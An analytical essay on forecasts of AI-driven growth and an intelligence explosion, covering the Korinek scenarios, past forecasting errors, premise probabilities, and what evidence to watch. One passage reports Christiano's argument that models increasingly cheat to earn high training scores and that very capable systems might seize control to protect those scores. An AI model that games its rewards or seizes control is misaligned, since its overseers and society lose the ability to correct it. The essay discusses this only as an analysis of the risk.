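In the extreme scenario, US output at the start of 2030 is 32.4% higher than it would be without AI and nearly 50% higher than in 2024. The second figure is larger because it includes the growth expected without AI. At 2% a year, that growth would take output from about $29.7 trillion in 2024 to $33.5 trillion, a rise of 12.7%, and 1.127 × 1.324 is 1.49. Measured from mid-2026, the extreme scenario's rise is 40%, or about 10% a year over three and a half years, with annual growth starting near today's rate and ending above 15%. The News International's *AI could boost US GDP to $44 trillion by 2030* described this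 as nearly doubling, but doubling would require output of about $60 trillion. It also quotes Clark admitting that the rise sounds "very outlandish".

For output to rise by 32%, AI has to be able to help with half of all work tasks, firms have to use it for 60% of those, and it has to more than double productivity where they use it. That raises total factor productivity by 13%. Much of the remaining gain comes from investment, since the stock of machines, buildings and computers ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI. If firms found it much harder to add capital, the gain in output would shrink to 21%.

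Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, so the middle one is not necessarily the most likely. The extreme one is not an upper limit, because the model leaves out advanced robots and much of the feedback from AI to research, and it cannot produce a singularity. According to Anthropic, some of the economists who reviewed the model considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment, while more than one thought the model understated how much AI could speed up technological progress.

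### The forecasting record

In 1965 Good thought that people would probably build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the century. He was at least a quarter of a century too early. Vinge predicted superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and Kurzweil predicted human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. These forecasts could still prove right. Kurzweil's 2029 date seemed eccentric for most of the time since he proposed it, but it is now near the middle of the range of dates under debate.

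Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions in mathematics. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. The best-known forecast of the early 2020s, Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors", compared the computing power used to train AI with that of the brain. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that Cotra's premises held up very well, but that its headline date in the 2050s now looks about twenty years too late.

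| Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: computers replace radiologists within about five years | Radiologists still in demand | Too fast |
| Amodei, 2025: AI writes 90% of code in three to six months | True at Anthropic by early 2026, but not elsewhere | Too fast |
| Todd, 2025: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September | Too slow |
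| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July | Too slow |
| *AI 2027*: largest AI company at $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026 | About $65 billion | Too slow |

Zvi Mowshowitz, who expects rapid progress, still judged Amodei's prediction "clearly wrong" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* (2026). Todd suggests, as a rule of thumb, that what company leaders expect in six months happens in six to eighteen. *AI 2027* underestimated revenue growth but overestimated the overall pace of progress. In July 2026, a preliminary update by the AI Futures Project put actual progress at about 75% of the predicted pace, up from 65%.

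These errors are a good reason to expect AI to improve faster than cautious people think, but they mostly stem from one mistake. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend that had begun in 2024 would last. Anyone who bet that it would fade went on to underestimate AI's progress in mathematics and programming, as well as its revenue. The same forecasters could be wrong in the opposite direction if the trend breaks.

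Sceptics have often been wrong when they said AI would never do something. When Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted AI's success in mathematics in July 2025, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But a list of failed "never" claims makes sceptics look worse than they are. The list can only grow, because a single success refutes such a claim and no amount of waiting can prove it. Claims with dates allow a fairer comparison, since either side can be proved wrong.

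### Why capability is weak evidence about output

The commentator Hanania points out in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that predicting that AI will improve quickly is different from predicting that it will transform the world. Hanania thinks people who predicted fast improvement have clearly been right, which makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. Todd underestimated the technology but was right that it would have little visible effect on output and employment by now.

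Geoffrey Hinton's radiology forecast shows how an expert on AI can misjudge its effects. Hinton, whose research helped to create modern AI, was broadly right that computers would learn to read scans, but wrong about what this would do to radiologists' jobs. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes his two reasons for the mistake. Cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who only read scans. If AI lets each radiologist read twice as many scans and the number of scans doubles, hospitals need as many radiologists as before. Hinton's expertise in neural networks gave him no special knowledge of the demand for scans or of what else radiologists do.

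Test scores and useful work can diverge. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than those forecasts implied. The data cover only five months, and they may understate progress because people hand over harder tasks as AI improves. Still, such data come closer to measuring economic value than a benchmark does.

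Someone with an excellent record of forecasting AI capability deserves attention on that subject. Forecasting economic growth is a different task because it requires predictions about firms, workers, customers and laws, and the same person's growth forecasts usually haven't been tested yet.

### Who gains from a forecast

AI companies need investors, and they benefit if those investors believe in a $44 trillion economy. Klement suspects that the AI experts' higher growth forecasts in the survey are partly "talking your own book". In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus argues that warnings of imminent, dangerous AI also gave its makers free publicity. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) relays a point from the website Gizmodo that urgency helps some safety organisations raise money, although Gizmodo thought it cynical to consider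 only that motive. Sceptics also have audiences and professions to protect.

A speaker's interest in a claim is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. Paul Christiano, for example, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but wants AI development to slow down. Ege Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, yet he expects full automation later than many people in the field. Evidence that outsiders can check deserves even more weight. A computer-verified proof is equally good whoever paid for it, unlike a company's estimate of its own productivity.

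### Multiplying the premises

The full claim needs all five premises: AI can do the research, the gains outpace the rising difficulty, no other input holds progress back, capability spreads quickly, and the result is beyond forecasting. If an undecided reader gives each premise a 50% chance, multiplying them gives the full claim a chance of about 3% (0.5⁵). An intelligence explosion needs only the first three premises, which gives it 12.5%.

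The five premises are linked, but this calculation treats them as independent. Suppose they all depend on how much extra intelligence helps with practical problems. If it helps a great deal, AI can do better research, get by with fewer experiments and ease its own adoption, so each premise has a 90% chance of holding. If it helps little, each has a 10% chance. A reader who thinks the two cases equally likely still gives every premise 50%. But the chance that all five hold is now about 30% (half of 0.9⁵), nearly ten times as high as before.

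Links between the premises can also lower their combined probability. If rapid progress in laboratories frightens governments into restricting AI, that progress makes quick diffusion less likely. Each premise therefore needs a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true, which is much harder to judge than a yes or no. Published figures, including Tadepalli's 49%, don't provide these conditional probabilities.

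People also easily forget that an outcome can have several causes. Explosive economic growth could follow an intelligence explosion, but it could also come from robots that build more robots while AI research advances slowly. If the research route has a 20% chance, and the robot route has a 10% chance in the cases where the research route fails, the total is 20% plus a tenth of 80%, or 28%. Refuting the intelligence explosion would still leave a 10% chance of explosive growth.

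Finding more ways that AI could transform civilisation supports the full claim of abrupt, unfathomable change less than it supports a weaker claim, because many of them would bring milder change. For example, a slow build-up of robots over forty years might make people enormously rich without being abrupt or hard to foresee.

### Three views from November 2026

Forecasters who seem far apart often disagree about one premise. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (November 2026) reported that Erdil put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, yielding AI more competent than any human expert, at around 20%. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, put it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he had placed human-level AI about three decades away, so if the two milestones are roughly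 the same, his date is now about 15 years earlier.

Erdil mainly doubts the premise that no other input limits progress. In his 2025 essay "The case for multi-decade AI timelines", he argued that AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as thinking, so automating the thinking may not be enough. This argument is consistent with expecting full automation by 2040, since fourteen years leaves time to build chips, collect data and develop robots.

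Patel's forecast changed most on whether AI can do AI research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His main evidence is AI's rapid progress where a computer can check the answers, such as in mathematics. The weak point is the inference from mathematics to AI research, because a proof is right or wrong, but a training method may have to run for months at full scale before anyone knows if it works.

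Nathan Lambert, who trains language models, rejects that inference. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he predicts that AI will become superhuman at the engineering behind large training runs within a few years. He expects this to make experiments far easier, but not to make the models "dramatically different in nature". In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that today's models lack basic learning abilities and that this makes them less useful at work. His forecast for laboratories in 2028 could therefore be right even if office work had changed little by then.

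Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made chatbots usable, focuses mainly on whether progress will keep accelerating. Infobae reports that he raised his probability of sustained acceleration from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, though he called the data low-confidence. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he accepts that AI research is "messier" than mathematics and depends more on computing power, but he expects the money and attention going into it to make up for some of that.

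His best-known statement, that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, depends on an assumption outside the five premises. In the lectures published as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), he argues that training rewards AI models for high scores, that they increasingly cheat to get them, and that no available fix is reliable. Very capable systems that cheat in this way might seize control to protect their scores. Someone could accept either this argument or his claims about speed without accepting the other.

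"High risk" is also vague without a number. In September, Christiano had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three. If all of that risk depended on sustained acceleration, his later change of mind would raise the 15% to about 20%. He puts the risk at roughly 50% only for a world that builds AI as fast as possible, which he does not expect. He also says that any such figure is a subjective opinion. A 20% risk of catastrophe would be appallingly high, but the catastrophe would still probably not happen.

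### Likelihood and stakes

People often confuse how likely an event is with how much it would matter. The huge stakes of an intelligence explosion don't make it more probable, but they are a reason not to ignore it even if it is unlikely.

Jones points out that the weak links that delay AI's benefits could bring forward its dangers. Suppose a major economic gain requires AI to surpass people at five kinds of work, while surpassing them at any one of the five would allow a serious attack. If each has an independent 50% chance of happening by some date, the chance of the gain is 3% and the chance that an attack has become possible is 97%. Real abilities tend to improve together, which narrows the gap, and defenders can use AI too. But the dangers would still tend to arrive before the benefits, so slow growth in output gives little reason to worry less about misuse.

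Even a temporary acceleration in AI progress, nowhere near a finite-time singularity, could be dangerous. Ord warns that AI research that speeds itself up would probably accelerate the creation of risks more than the work of reducing them, such as safety research and public debate. It would also produce larger jumps between one model and the next, leaving society less chance to learn from the mistakes of intermediate systems. If a government needs a year to notice a problem and respond, AI developers make a year of progress in that time at today's pace, and three years of progress if the pace triples.

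It would therefore be sensible for a finance ministry to work out how to support people if unemployment reached 12%, as it does in this scenario. But borrowing against the tax revenue of the scenario's $44 trillion economy would be reckless, because that economy has perhaps a small chance of existing.

### What should change a reader's mind

An observation is informative only if the two sides expected different things. Almost everyone expected AI to have little effect on output by 2026, so the flat figures should change nobody's forecast much. By contrast, evidence four times as likely if an explosion was coming as if it wasn't would raise Erdil's probability of one from 20% to 50%, because it would turn odds of one to four into even odds.

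One early test of the scenarios for 2030 is the share of work tasks for which people use AI. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could help with about 14% of work tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4% of all tasks. On their model's curves, that 1.4% rises by the start of 2028 to about 2% in the modest scenario, 4% in the substantial one and 7.5% in the extreme one.

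| What to watch | Points to abrupt change | Points to slow spread |
|---|---|---|
| Pace of the best models | Doubles again without faster growth in computing power | Returns to the pace of 2024 and 2025 |
| AI research | AI chooses the questions, and outsiders confirm that its choices pay off | People still direct the open-ended work at the end of 2028 |
| A shortage of chips | Progress continues at the same speed | Progress slows along with the supply |
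| Share of work tasks done with AI, early 2028 | Above 7% | About 2% |
| Robots | One machine does many kinds of physical work at human speed and cost | Each new job needs its own development |
| Total factor productivity outside technology companies | Grows by more than 3% a year for several years | Stays near 1% after the data-centre boom ends |

The rows test different premises, so their results may differ. The first three could all point to abrupt change while the last three pointed to slow spread. That would mean an intelligence explosion was under way in an economy that had barely begun to change.

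Several measures make sense whatever the evidence turns out to show, and the cheapest is better statistics. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) calls for more money for statistical agencies, regular surveys of AI use, and reporting requirements for AI laboratories and other firms. In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter urging research and guardrails before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution" (Fortune, 2026). The signatories included Daron Acemoglu, whose estimates of AI's effect on growth are among the lowest.

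Help for displaced workers is useful after an ordinary recession as well as an extraordinary one. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 72% of economists supported retraining aimed at AI's effects, compared with 37% for a universal basic income and 14% for a job guarantee. They cite a study which found that an American programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade shortened unemployment by more than three months on average and raised earnings by over $18,000. Retraining would be less useful if AI learned the new jobs as quickly as people did, so other measures would be needed too. Stronger security at banks and virology laboratories also protects against human attackers, whatever AI does.

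In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz argues that a good plan has to work whether or not superintelligence arrives in 2027. Many people think a general slowdown fails that test, because it gives up benefits if the danger is distant. Agreeing in advance on what would trigger a slowdown, and who could verify it, gives up much less. Governments could do that while forecasters still disagree, but it would be hard to do during an intelligence explosion.
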